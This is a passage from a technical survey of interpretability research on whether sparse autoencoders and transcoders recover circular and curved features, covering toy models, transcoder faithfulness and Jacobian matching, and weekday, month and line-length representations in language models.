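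On the benchmark, the groups matched the true shapes well, and reconstructions from single groups reproduced the geometry of all eight kinds of shape. The method worked even for SAEs outside the capture regime, but how well it worked depended on k. Links within groups were weak at low k, where different shapes shared atoms, and clearest at k between about 8 and 16. At higher k, the groups broke into fragments. Exact reconstruction needs ten or eleven active atoms, which is within the 8 to 16 range, so capture is more plausible there than at k = 4, where restricted R² peaks.

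### High scores without the right features

The usual scores can also be misleading when the true features are ordinary single directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, independently of each other. The SAEs had 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. Korznikov and colleagues counted a direction as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

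When all directions were equally common, a JumpReLU SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active atoms for a batch of inputs rather than for each input, did no better. Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions far more common than others, as they seem to be in language models. Both designs explained 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU recovered 225 directions (7%) and BatchTopK 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common.

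A revised version of the paper reports that ordinary TopK is an exception. When frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three designs tested recovered only 7% to 9%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the other designs' failure in that case cannot be due to the data alone.

Nobody has a list of the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared normally trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the atoms keep their random starting directions and only the encoder is trained. In the second, the atoms can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions. In the third, the encoder's directions stay random, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each atom, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. If the usual scores measured whether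 an SAE had found the network's features, the normally trained SAEs should score much higher than the restricted ones.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active atoms, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B:

| Training | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one atom | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
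| Atoms near random starting directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The prediction test uses labels such as a text's topic or a person's profession, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each atom and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. These predictions were 90% accurate for normal training and 87% accurate for the best handicapped version.

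The full comparison is less damaging to SAEs than these closest pairs of numbers. The handicapped version with random atoms comes closest to normal training on prediction but does much worse on editing. Across several layers and models, normal training explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better on prediction in 21 of them and on editing in 20.

The second handicap is also milder than it sounds, because an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction it has learned. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, the prediction score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that these two scores depend little on where the atoms point.

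The conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has become narrower since the first version appeared in February 2026. That version's abstract ended with the claim that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract on the ICML 2026 website concludes instead that current scores are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

Two other papers support the narrower claim. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs get similar reconstruction and labelling scores on a trained transformer and on one with random weights. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to level off while the atoms from separate training runs are barely more similar than expected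 by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues discuss the objection that atoms might be meaningful in groups even if not alone. This possibility matters for circles, and they tested it by predicting each concept from five atoms instead of one. Normal training beat the best handicapped version by only 3% to 8%. This is weak evidence about circles because the concepts were categories such as sentiment and programming language, and five atoms can predict a category without spanning a circle's plane.

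Their recovery score doesn't work for circles either. A circle has no set of true directions for atoms to match, and with five evenly spaced atoms the score would count every direction in the circle's plane as recovered. Restricted R² and the Ising groups are better suited to circles because they score sets of atoms. However, restricted R² requires the true shape, so researchers can apply it to a language model only after finding the circle another way.

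### Shapes that no network uses

Both circle experiments use artificial data with the shapes built into it. Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark tests what an SAE would recover if real networks added shapes together in this way, but they say they are not claiming that networks do.

The artificial shapes are also independent, so a point's position on one circle gives no information about its position on another. Any two particular shapes appear together in only about 0.5% of the activations, so an SAE gains little from an atom that combines them. In the network for addition modulo 113, by contrast, each number determines its position on all five circles. An SAE design could therefore do well on the benchmark and still merge those circles.

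The other difference is that no later layer uses the artificial activations. Nothing rotates the points or adds two angles, so there is no output that changing an atom could affect. For a network that adds hours on a clock face, it would matter a great deal whether the dictionary had four atoms at right angles or one for each hour, because only the four atoms correspond to the cosines and sines that the network uses. On artificial data, both dictionaries can reconstruct the twelve points perfectly, and nothing in the data makes either one a better account of the circle.

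## Toy models where a dictionary gets the right answer by another method

Researchers read a transcoder as an account of how a layer works, but it learns only from the layer's inputs and outputs. It can therefore produce the right outputs by a different method, which is a worse failure than a poor SAE's awkward description of a network's activations. Sorting programs can also reach the same result by different methods. Selection sort finds the smallest item, puts it first and repeats this with the rest of the list. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both turn 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and no collection of inputs and outputs would show which one a program uses.

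Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting to explain mechanistic faithfulness, a property that a transcoder may lack. A mechanistically faithful replacement produces the same outputs as the original by the same method. Olah thinks he underappreciated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs, which model representations, to transcoders, which model computation. He worries most that a replacement that uses a different method may generalise differently to inputs unlike the training data.

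A transcoder replaces one layer at a time and must match the network after every step, which limits how much its method can differ from the network's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But this constraint does little to rule out a different method for modular addition, because a single MLP can combine two numbers into their sum on its own.

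### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector. Two ReLUs can do this exactly for each entry, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the faithful transcoder has two atoms per entry. When each input entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly these atoms. Olah applied the sparsity penalty to the tanh of each coefficient, which levels off as the coefficient grows and so behaves more like L0. With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoder learned duplicate atoms.

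He then made one input recur. This input, p, has 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else, and in one experiment it made up 5% of the data. The absolute-value function treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned an atom for it, with the output

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b).

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the three entries add up to 3, so the coefficient is 1 and the output is exactly p. On a random input, the atom is active only if all three entries are non-zero and add up to more than 2. When all three are non-zero, their sum exceeds 2 only once in 48 times. The atom therefore causes little error on other inputs, and it lowers the L0 on p from 3 to 1.

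The ordinary atoms for the three entries also changed so that they did not activate on p. For example, an atom that computes x₁ − x₂ − x₃ is inactive on p but still gives the right answer when x₁ is positive and x₂ and x₃ are zero.

Olah calls the new atom a datapoint feature. It would be faithful if the original network had memorised p, as real networks probably do with some inputs, but here the original function has no special rule for p. Datapoint features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

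To measure memorisation, Olah takes an atom's output on p, finds its length in the direction of p and subtracts the largest of its first three entries, counting negative results as zero. The datapoint feature outputs 1 in all three entries, so its length along p is √3, or 1.73, and its score is 0.73. An ordinary atom for x₁ has a length of 0.58 along p and a largest entry of 1, so it scores zero. Olah describes the measure as crude. It also requires knowing which input was repeated, and a real training set could contain a great many repeated inputs.

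### Matching derivatives

The faithful and unfaithful transcoders give the same output on p but different outputs on inputs close to it. If the first entry of p falls from 1 to 0.9, the absolute-value function lowers only the first output. The datapoint feature in the example above lowers all three outputs to 0.9, because it has one coefficient for the whole pattern.

This difference shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. At p, the top-left 3×3 block of the function's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the unfaithful transcoder's Jacobian, all nine of these entries are 1.

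Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. Computing this in full would be very expensive for a large layer. Olah instead picks a random direction and penalises the difference between the two layers' responses to a small push in that direction, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

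He also has a more general reason to use Jacobians. A layer's weights can change while its method stays the same, for example if someone renumbers the neurons, or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. Neither change affects the Jacobian of a ReLU layer, because the Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons of output weights multiplied by input weights.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the atoms for the three entries remained slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could match the Jacobian illegitimately, using atoms with large weights and a very negative offset. These atoms are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they have large derivatives. A perfect match may also not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian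 to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones that a good explanation should ignore. He presents all of this as preliminary, with low confidence.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues later compared Jacobians on a real 18-layer language model and found that larger transcoders seemed to match the MLP less well. Sparsity is one limit on the match, because each active atom adds a rank-1 matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, so the total rank cannot exceed L0. They propose a replacement whose active items each apply a small matrix to the input instead of adding a fixed direction to the output. Its Jacobians matched the MLP's substantially better at the same L0.

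Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and an MLP in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all the agreement came from atoms that closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP. The other atoms together reached only about 0.05, which is low for atoms that are supposed to explain what the layer computes, although 1 may be the wrong target because of the blurring that Olah describes. These figures cover only very small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

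### Two steps described as one

A transcoder that spans several layers has more room to differ from the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses one called a cross-layer transcoder. Each atom reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers build up a feature together, one atom can represent it instead of one per layer.

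However, an atom can also write the result of a later step without representing the earlier step that leads to it. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this on a network whose circuit they had set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where every input is −1 or 1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. In the first MLP, two neurons compare a with b. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and the other does the same with a and b swapped, so one of them outputs 1 if the two inputs differ. Two more neurons compare c with d in the same way. The second MLP has one neuron, which adds these four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is 1 only if both XORs are true.

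A cross-layer transcoder with 32 atoms per layer was trained on all 16 inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer atoms and no second-layer atoms. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. In the transcoder, the inputs therefore determine the answer in a single step, but in the real network, deleting the second-layer neuron removes the answer entirely. Separate transcoders for the two layers, trained on the same data, did recover the second step.

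The sparsity objective favours the shortcut. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, a faithful description needs three active atoms, two for the XORs and one for the AND, while the shortcut needs only one atom that detects the whole combination. Once an atom is active, it can write to another layer without raising L0. Some penalties also depend on the size of an atom's outputs, but they measure it as the norm of its outputs to all layers, joined into one vector. The penalty for writing equally strongly to four layers is then only twice the penalty for writing to one, while using four separate atoms would quadruple it.

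One reader objected in an online discussion that the toy model would be more convincing if the researchers had found inputs on which the transcoder and the network disagree. The reader said faithfulness matters only where it affects predictions outside the training distribution, and suggested inputs other than −1 and 1 as an easy test. The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two programs that multiply every pair of numbers correctly are still different programs if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

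A short calculation, not part of the study, supports the researchers on this point. It uses the atom ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and the three others that detect the remaining true cases. For every input between −1 and 1, these four atoms add up to exactly the network's answer, because in that range the second-layer neuron also equals |a − b| + |c − d| − 3 whenever it is active. Their derivatives agree there too. But at a = b = 0, c = 2 and d = −1, the network outputs 1 and the atoms output 0. If we erase the four intermediate values between the layers, the network always outputs 0, while the atoms, which depend only on the original inputs, still output 1 in the true cases. The trained transcoder may not have used these exact atoms, but the example shows that testing on new inputs can miss an unfaithful circuit that intervening on the intermediate values would reveal.

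Another reader asked whether the shortcut matters, since a single layer can compute this function. The researchers answered that a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task. Their toy model has only 16 possible inputs, and they acknowledge that a lookup table may not be feasible for larger problems. But a lookup table for addition modulo 113 would need 12,769 entries, far fewer than the millions of atoms in some dictionaries that researchers have trained.

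The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active atoms in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a milder imbalance in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Its cross-layer transcoder could distribute 360 active atoms freely, an average of 10 per layer. Layer 16, one of the hardest to reconstruct, received 14.4, but the much easier layer 3 received almost as many, 13.8, and the last layer received 0.9. The paper connects the surplus in early layers with how easily atoms there can write to later ones. The counts cannot show whether those early atoms skip steps that the model actually performs.

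Lange and colleagues suggest penalising an atom's output to each layer separately, so that writing to four layers is penalised four times as much as writing to one. They had not tested this, and a reader who tried it on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how the active atoms were distributed.

### Recovering neurons that are known in advance

Training a dictionary on what a layer does, as well as what it outputs, can still improve the dictionary. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model in which they could check this, and trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, so its output is the sum of eight known value vectors, one for each active neuron. A dictionary should recover these vectors.

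They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same MLP, both with 8,192 atoms and eight active at a time. The transcoder seems to have the harder task, because only the SAE receives the output it has to rebuild. Yet the transcoder's normalised error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. They also matched each true value vector to its most similar atom, and the average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. With 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space, the average would be roughly 0.24.

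Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the transcoder's stricter constraints. An SAE's directions only have to reconstruct the outputs, whereas a transcoder's atoms must also respond to the right inputs. The transcoder has the same form as this unusual MLP, but that doesn't fully explain its advantage, because it also did better with four or 16 active atoms and with two other sparsity rules, where the forms differ. The SAE's own assumption also holds exactly in this model, since every output is a sparse sum of fixed directions.

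However, the transcoder's cosine similarity of 0.71 is far from perfect. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder could have copied the MLP exactly with eight active atoms. Some of the shortfall may come from neurons that are active too rarely to affect the error much. Even so, a transcoder can predict about 99% of a layer's output without finding the layer's own parts.

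The result carries over only partly to modular addition. The testbed's neurons are sparse and each was meant to have its own meaning, whereas the neurons of a network that adds by rotation are far from sparse. A transcoder that copied the addition network's neurons would be faithful, but the sparsity penalty would discourage this.

### Applying this to rotation

None of the three toy models contains a circle, so I am inferring from them how a dictionary might handle rotation. A layer could add hours on a clock face by rotating, while a transcoder could memorise the addition table, with one atom for each of the 144 pairs. The two methods would give the same point on the circle for every trained pair. Lindsey and colleagues report transcoder features in Claude that look like entries in such a table.

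Suppose that each atom is active only close to its own pair, with the coefficient

10 × ReLU(cos Δa + cos Δb − 1.9),

where Δa and Δb are the angles between the two inputs and the hours that the atom stands for. Now start from 2 + 3 and turn the first hand forwards by 4 degrees. The rotating layer's output also turns by 4 degrees. The table's output does not turn at all, because only the atom for 2 + 3 is active, and it can only become weaker. The derivatives therefore differ at the trained pair itself.

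Between trained pairs, the output depends on the width of the atoms. If the first hand is halfway between 2 and 3, the atoms for 2 + 3 and 3 + 3 are equally active, so the output points in the right direction but is 27% too long. If we make the atoms narrower by raising the threshold from 1.9 to 1.98 (and rescale them to match), no atom is active at that midpoint and the output is zero. A test at the midpoint that checks only the output's direction could therefore fail to detect a lookup table with wide atoms.

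Derivatives have helped to distinguish methods of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients of a network's output scores with respect to its two input embeddings. The average cosine similarity between these gradients was 99% in their main Pizza network and 33% in their main Clock network, although both had learned to add.

Jacobian matching would also require more active atoms than the table uses. Suppose a layer computes the cosine and sine of a + b at five frequencies by the multiplication rule. With b held fixed, the layer rotates the point for a in five planes, so its Jacobian with respect to that point has rank 10. A table with one active atom has a Jacobian of rank at most 1. To match the layer, a transcoder would need at least ten active atoms, which the sparsity penalty discourages. If the layer's input keeps a and b separate, the alternative proposed by Lindsey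 and colleagues could use one matrix for each value of b to rotate the points for every a, replacing 12,769 table entries with 113 matrices.

Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity, and he mentions curved features that a dictionary approximates with many separate atoms as a possible failure of simplicity. Such a description is harder to understand but not necessarily wrong, which seems fair for a ring of atoms around a circle. An addition table is also unfaithful, because it wrongly predicts what happens when the inputs change.

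A transcoder that has memorised pairs should also fail on new ones, because it would have no entry for them. Researchers could test this by training a transcoder on activations from the 30% of pairs used to train the p = 113 network, then substituting it for the MLP on the remaining pairs. A transcoder that had learned to rotate would still add these correctly.

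## Dictionaries trained on language models: weekdays, months and years

Researchers knew the correct answers for the toy models because they had built them in. They don't have known answers for language models, but weekdays and months repeat in a cycle, so researchers can look for circles in how a model represents these and check how a dictionary represents them.

### Finding circles by grouping atoms

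Engels and colleagues used the method that had worked on their two artificial circles, grouping atoms by direction and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They began with GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and an existing SAE with about 25,000 atoms for its layer 7. A clustering algorithm sorted the atoms into 1,000 groups, and the researchers inspected about 500 by eye. In three groups, the rebuilt activations formed a circle in the right order, one for the days of the week, one for the months, and one for the years of the 20th century.

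These circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component is an intensity that also sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

To test whether an automatic method would have picked out the same groups, Engels and colleagues scored all 1,000 groups by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the indices put days 8th and years 12th but months only 105th. The scores therefore narrow the search a lot, but a person still has to recognise the circle. The researchers could not tell whether the other high-scoring groups were features they had failed to understand.

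They also trained their own SAEs on Mistral 7B, a larger model. The first clustering algorithm was hard to run on 65,536 atoms, so they linked each atom to the two most similar ones and dropped any link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Each set of atoms that remained connected became a group. For layer 8, this gave about 2,700 groups, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found days and months again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other group that was clearly irreducible.

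The weekday group appears over a fairly wide range of thresholds. If the threshold is too low, everything merges into one group, and if it is too high, every atom ends up alone.

### Whether the models use the circles

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues therefore gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every duration up to a full cycle:

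| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 represents weekdays and months as circles but can't do this arithmetic, so finding a circle in a dictionary is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

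In 17 of its 19 wrong answers on months, Mistral named the month just before the right one. A slightly inaccurate angle would produce this error, but so would a miscount along a line. Mistral also failed all seven weekday prompts that add seven days. These should be the easiest cases for a clean rotation, because a full turn leaves every day where it was.

To test whether the circle affects the answer, the researchers reduced the activations at the starting day to five principal components and fitted a linear map (a probe) from these components to points on a circle. They then edited the activation by moving it to another day's point and replacing everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer for the new day, so a negative number means that the edit worked. In early layers, editing the circle had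 almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activation. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the end of the prompt.

The researchers also placed the activation at points that no real prompt produces, at distances between 0 and 2 from the centre. The real days lie at distance 1. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. This supports the view that the model uses the plane as a unit, because the result would be hard to explain if the model used the two coordinates separately. But it does not show that the model adds by rotating, because a model that used a lookup table could also start by identifying the nearest day.

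The answer also lies on a circle, although this circle is harder to see. Engels and colleagues subtracted from Mistral's layer 25 activations everything that separate terms for the starting day and the duration could explain. The remainder formed a clear circle with the answers in order. The subtraction leaves such a circle intact because neither input alone gives any information about the answer. If the seven answers had random directions, the remainder would not have formed an ordered circle.

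None of these tests used the SAE, since the probes came directly from the activations. So the researchers repeated the weekday edits in the plane that the grouped atoms had given them:

| Layer of Mistral 7B edited | Plane from the SAE, layer 8 | Probe fitted at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.01 | −2.58 |
| 6 | −2.32 | 0.029 |

At layer 8, the SAE's plane works slightly less well than the probe's. At layer 6, the probe's plane doesn't work at all, while the SAE's works as well as it does at layer 8. Engels and colleagues see this as a hint that the SAE's plane is closer to the model's own feature. The difference could also come from the training data. The SAE was trained on more than a billion tokens of varied text, whereas the probe was fitted to activations from only 49 very similar prompts and could have picked up details specific to one layer.

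This is the best evidence that a dictionary can lead to a circle that a language model uses, but the individual atoms were not enough on their own. The researchers also had to group them, choose the second and third components, and use the correct labels to fit the positions of the days within the plane.

### Llama 3.1 8B: many overlapping pieces

Bhalla and colleagues instead started from the concepts, writing prompts that vary one at a time, such as the time and day, the temperature, a person's age or a colour's hex code. They recorded activations at layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and plots of the main components showed smooth shapes, including a circle for days and a helix for years. The shapes also affect the model's output. When they moved an activation step by step from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly.

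They then trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, using five designs: standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. For each concept, they measured restricted R², the share of the variance that a few chosen atoms can reconstruct on their own.

No small group of atoms was enough to capture the shapes. The score rose as the researchers allowed more atoms and levelled off only well above the number of dimensions each shape occupies. Some excess is unavoidable for a centred circle, because two atoms with non-negative coefficients cannot rebuild it, but the researchers conclude that the shapes are spread across many partly redundant atoms. Their graph averages over all concepts and designs, so it doesn't show how far the weekday circle itself is from being captured.

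The individual atoms show the same fragmentation. For years, each of the ten strongest atoms has a tuning curve (a graph of its activity against the year) that rises and falls smoothly and overlaps neighbouring curves. In most of the SAEs, some atoms carry information about the decade and others are active every ten years, apparently in response to the last digit. For days, different atoms respond most strongly in different regions around the circle. These regions are wedges for TopK and have flat boundaries for the L1 design, as the theory of SAE encoders predicts.

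The atoms that repeat every ten years may represent places on a circle with a period of ten, like the ring atoms that would respond to every eighth number in the network for p = 113, or they may only detect the year's last digit. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year into a token of three digits and a token of one, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, which for 1987 is "7". Both kinds of atom would therefore have the same tuning curve, so the curve alone cannot distinguish them.

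Bhalla and colleagues took only three atoms for days and three for colours. When they projected the original activations onto the space spanned by each set of three directions, the continuous shape was easy to see. The shape was less faithful when they rebuilt the activations from the atoms' coefficients or used the coefficients themselves as coordinates. The directions of a few atoms can therefore span the right space even when their coefficients reproduce the shape poorly.

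### Does this explain unstable dictionaries and weak steering?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved shapes explain two known problems with SAEs. Separate training runs produce different atoms, and steering the model's behaviour by adding a single atom's direction to the activation often works badly.

On the first problem, they compared atoms across SAEs. The directions matched poorly, activity on random text matched slightly better, and activity on the points of one concept matched closely. This fits the idea that different sets of atoms can tile the same curve.

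However, the comparison cannot establish what causes the instability. It compares SAEs of different designs, but the instability also occurs when someone trains the same design twice. And any two SAEs that reconstruct a shape accurately must preserve the relations between its points, whatever makes their atoms differ. Dictionaries can also fail without any curves, as most SAE designs did on the artificial single directions of Korznikov and colleagues. Curved shapes probably cause some of the instability, but nobody has measured how much.

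The claim about steering is less well supported, because the paper reports no test in which a single atom steers the model. The successful edits instead moved activations between averages along the shape.

Geometry makes the claim plausible. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and we add an atom that points at Tuesday. To end up closer to Tuesday than to any other day, we need a strength above 1 if we start one day away, 2.25 from two days away, and 1.80 from three days away. A strength of 1.5 would work from Monday but not from Sunday. A strength of 2.3 would work from every day, but from Monday it would put the activation about three times as far from the centre as a real day. Replacing the old day instead of adding the new one to it avoids both problems.

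It is unclear how much the distance from the centre matters. In the tests on Mistral, the angle determined the answer even at distances that no real prompt produces, but the largest distance tested was 2. A fair test of the explanation would use single atoms to steer a circular concept and a concept that lies along a line, and check whether only the circular one is difficult to steer.

### Why grouping by similarity worked in one study and failed in another

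The two studies seem to disagree about how to find the atoms that belong to a circle. Engels and colleagues found weekdays by grouping atoms with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues report that grouping by similarity fails, and they recommend looking at which atoms are active together.

As evidence, they compared nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature, using five measures of how closely each pair is related. A good measure should be high for two atoms from the same concept and low for two from different concepts. The couplings of the Ising model did this best, together with a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that the other is. Neither cosine similarity nor the correlation between the atoms' strengths separated the concepts.

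| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Engels and colleagues | Engels and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Layer | 7 of 12 | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Atoms in the dictionary | About 25,000 | 65,536 | 32,768 or 65,536 |
| Atoms compared | All | All | Nine |
| Question | Does any group form a circle? | Does any group form a circle? | Do three atoms for one concept stand out as a group? |
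| Result for similarity | Weekday circle found | Weekday circle found | No clear groups |

I think the number of atoms matters most here, although the models, layers and dictionaries also differ, and any of these could explain the disagreement. In a flat ring of seven atoms, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, atoms two places apart have −0.22, and atoms three places apart have −0.90. When all seven atoms are present, the Mistral method links each one to its neighbours, and these links connect the whole ring. If we keep only three of the seven, the links may no longer connect them.

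How the three atoms are chosen could make this worse. If Bhalla and colleagues used the same procedure as for restricted R², each choice removes the chosen atom's direction from what is left to explain, which favours atoms at large angles to the earlier ones. On the ring of seven, this procedure would choose three atoms so far apart that every pair has a negative cosine similarity. Cosine similarity would then fail on a circle that the Mistral method finds easily.

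The cone may also have helped. If each weekday atom contains the shared intensity direction with the same weight as its circular component, the similarity between neighbouring days rises from 0.62 to 0.81, and no pair has negative similarity. Grouping by similarity could then find weekdays because the atoms share a "weekday" direction, not because they lie on a circle. That would also fit the small number of circles found in about 2,000 groups.

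The results are therefore compatible, because similar directions are enough to find some circles, while the Llama comparison shows that related atoms need not have similar directions. The comparison is weaker evidence of how often the method fails on a complete dictionary. Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often atoms are active together.

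Grouping by activity has its own limits. On a BatchTopK SAE, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a group related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific writing. The paper doesn't list the weekday circle among the concepts recovered this way. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because atoms that respond to several concepts blur the pattern. To compare the two methods, someone would have to run both on the same dictionary and count how many of a known circle's atoms each one returns.

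### Counting characters in a line

The studies of weekdays and years examine how a model stores a value. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curved representation. The task was to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

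The researchers used a dictionary with 10 million features, trained on several layers at once. Ten of its features track the number of characters so far. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and usually two features are active at a time.

These features tile a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages traced a twisting curve with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The ten features alone closely reproduced this curve, with slight kinks at the features' directions. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

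Attention heads compare the count with the line width. A head computes how much weight to give an earlier token from the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier one. Some heads rotate one curve against the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. The dot product is then large when the line is almost full.

A circle makes the principle clear, although the real curve is not a closed circle. Put the count i at angle wi and the width k at angle wk, and turn the count forwards by e characters. The dot product is

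cos(w(i + e − k)),

which reaches its maximum when exactly e characters remain. This has the same form as the score cos(w(a + b − c)) in modular addition. With a single number for each quantity, the dot product would simply multiply the two, and the result would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One head is not precise enough to separate all the values, since the first head that Gurnee and colleagues studied gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the three heads' outputs separates all the values. Similarly, several frequencies together rule out wrong answers in the network for p = 113.

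Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The count can be described by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve. The researchers had first used probes instead of features, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The features led them to the right quantities. For instance, one head's strongest connection was between "the current count is 35 to 50" and "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long". Several counting features were often active at once, at different strengths, which suggested that they were dividing up something continuous.

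The researchers could not see the rotation from the features alone, so they trained a separate probe for every count and every width, using the correct values as labels, and passed the probes through the head's weights. They call the many features and links in the feature-based account a "complexity tax" on the explanation. If each quantity has ten features, the single rotation becomes a table of up to a hundred links. They add that the geometric description takes a lot of work to obtain and works best when researchers already know which quantity varies.

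They also found the same counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting by line width, which weakens the case for a general link between curves and unstable dictionaries. One reason may be that a line of text has a beginning, unlike a circle. A curve with two ends and widening ranges constrains where the atoms can be placed more than a circle does.

T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, also found SAE features with hill-shaped tuning curves for position in the line. The labels that a language model wrote for these features often missed their role in counting, so someone who read only the labels might not have noticed that the model being studied was counting.

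### Units with more than one dimension

One could train a dictionary with multidimensional units rather than group atoms after training. Dooms and Gauderis proposed this in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* develops the idea.

An SAE atom responds to a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A unit of a bilinear autoencoder responds to a weighted sum of their products. For two perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, each of length 1, a unit can compute

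z = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)².

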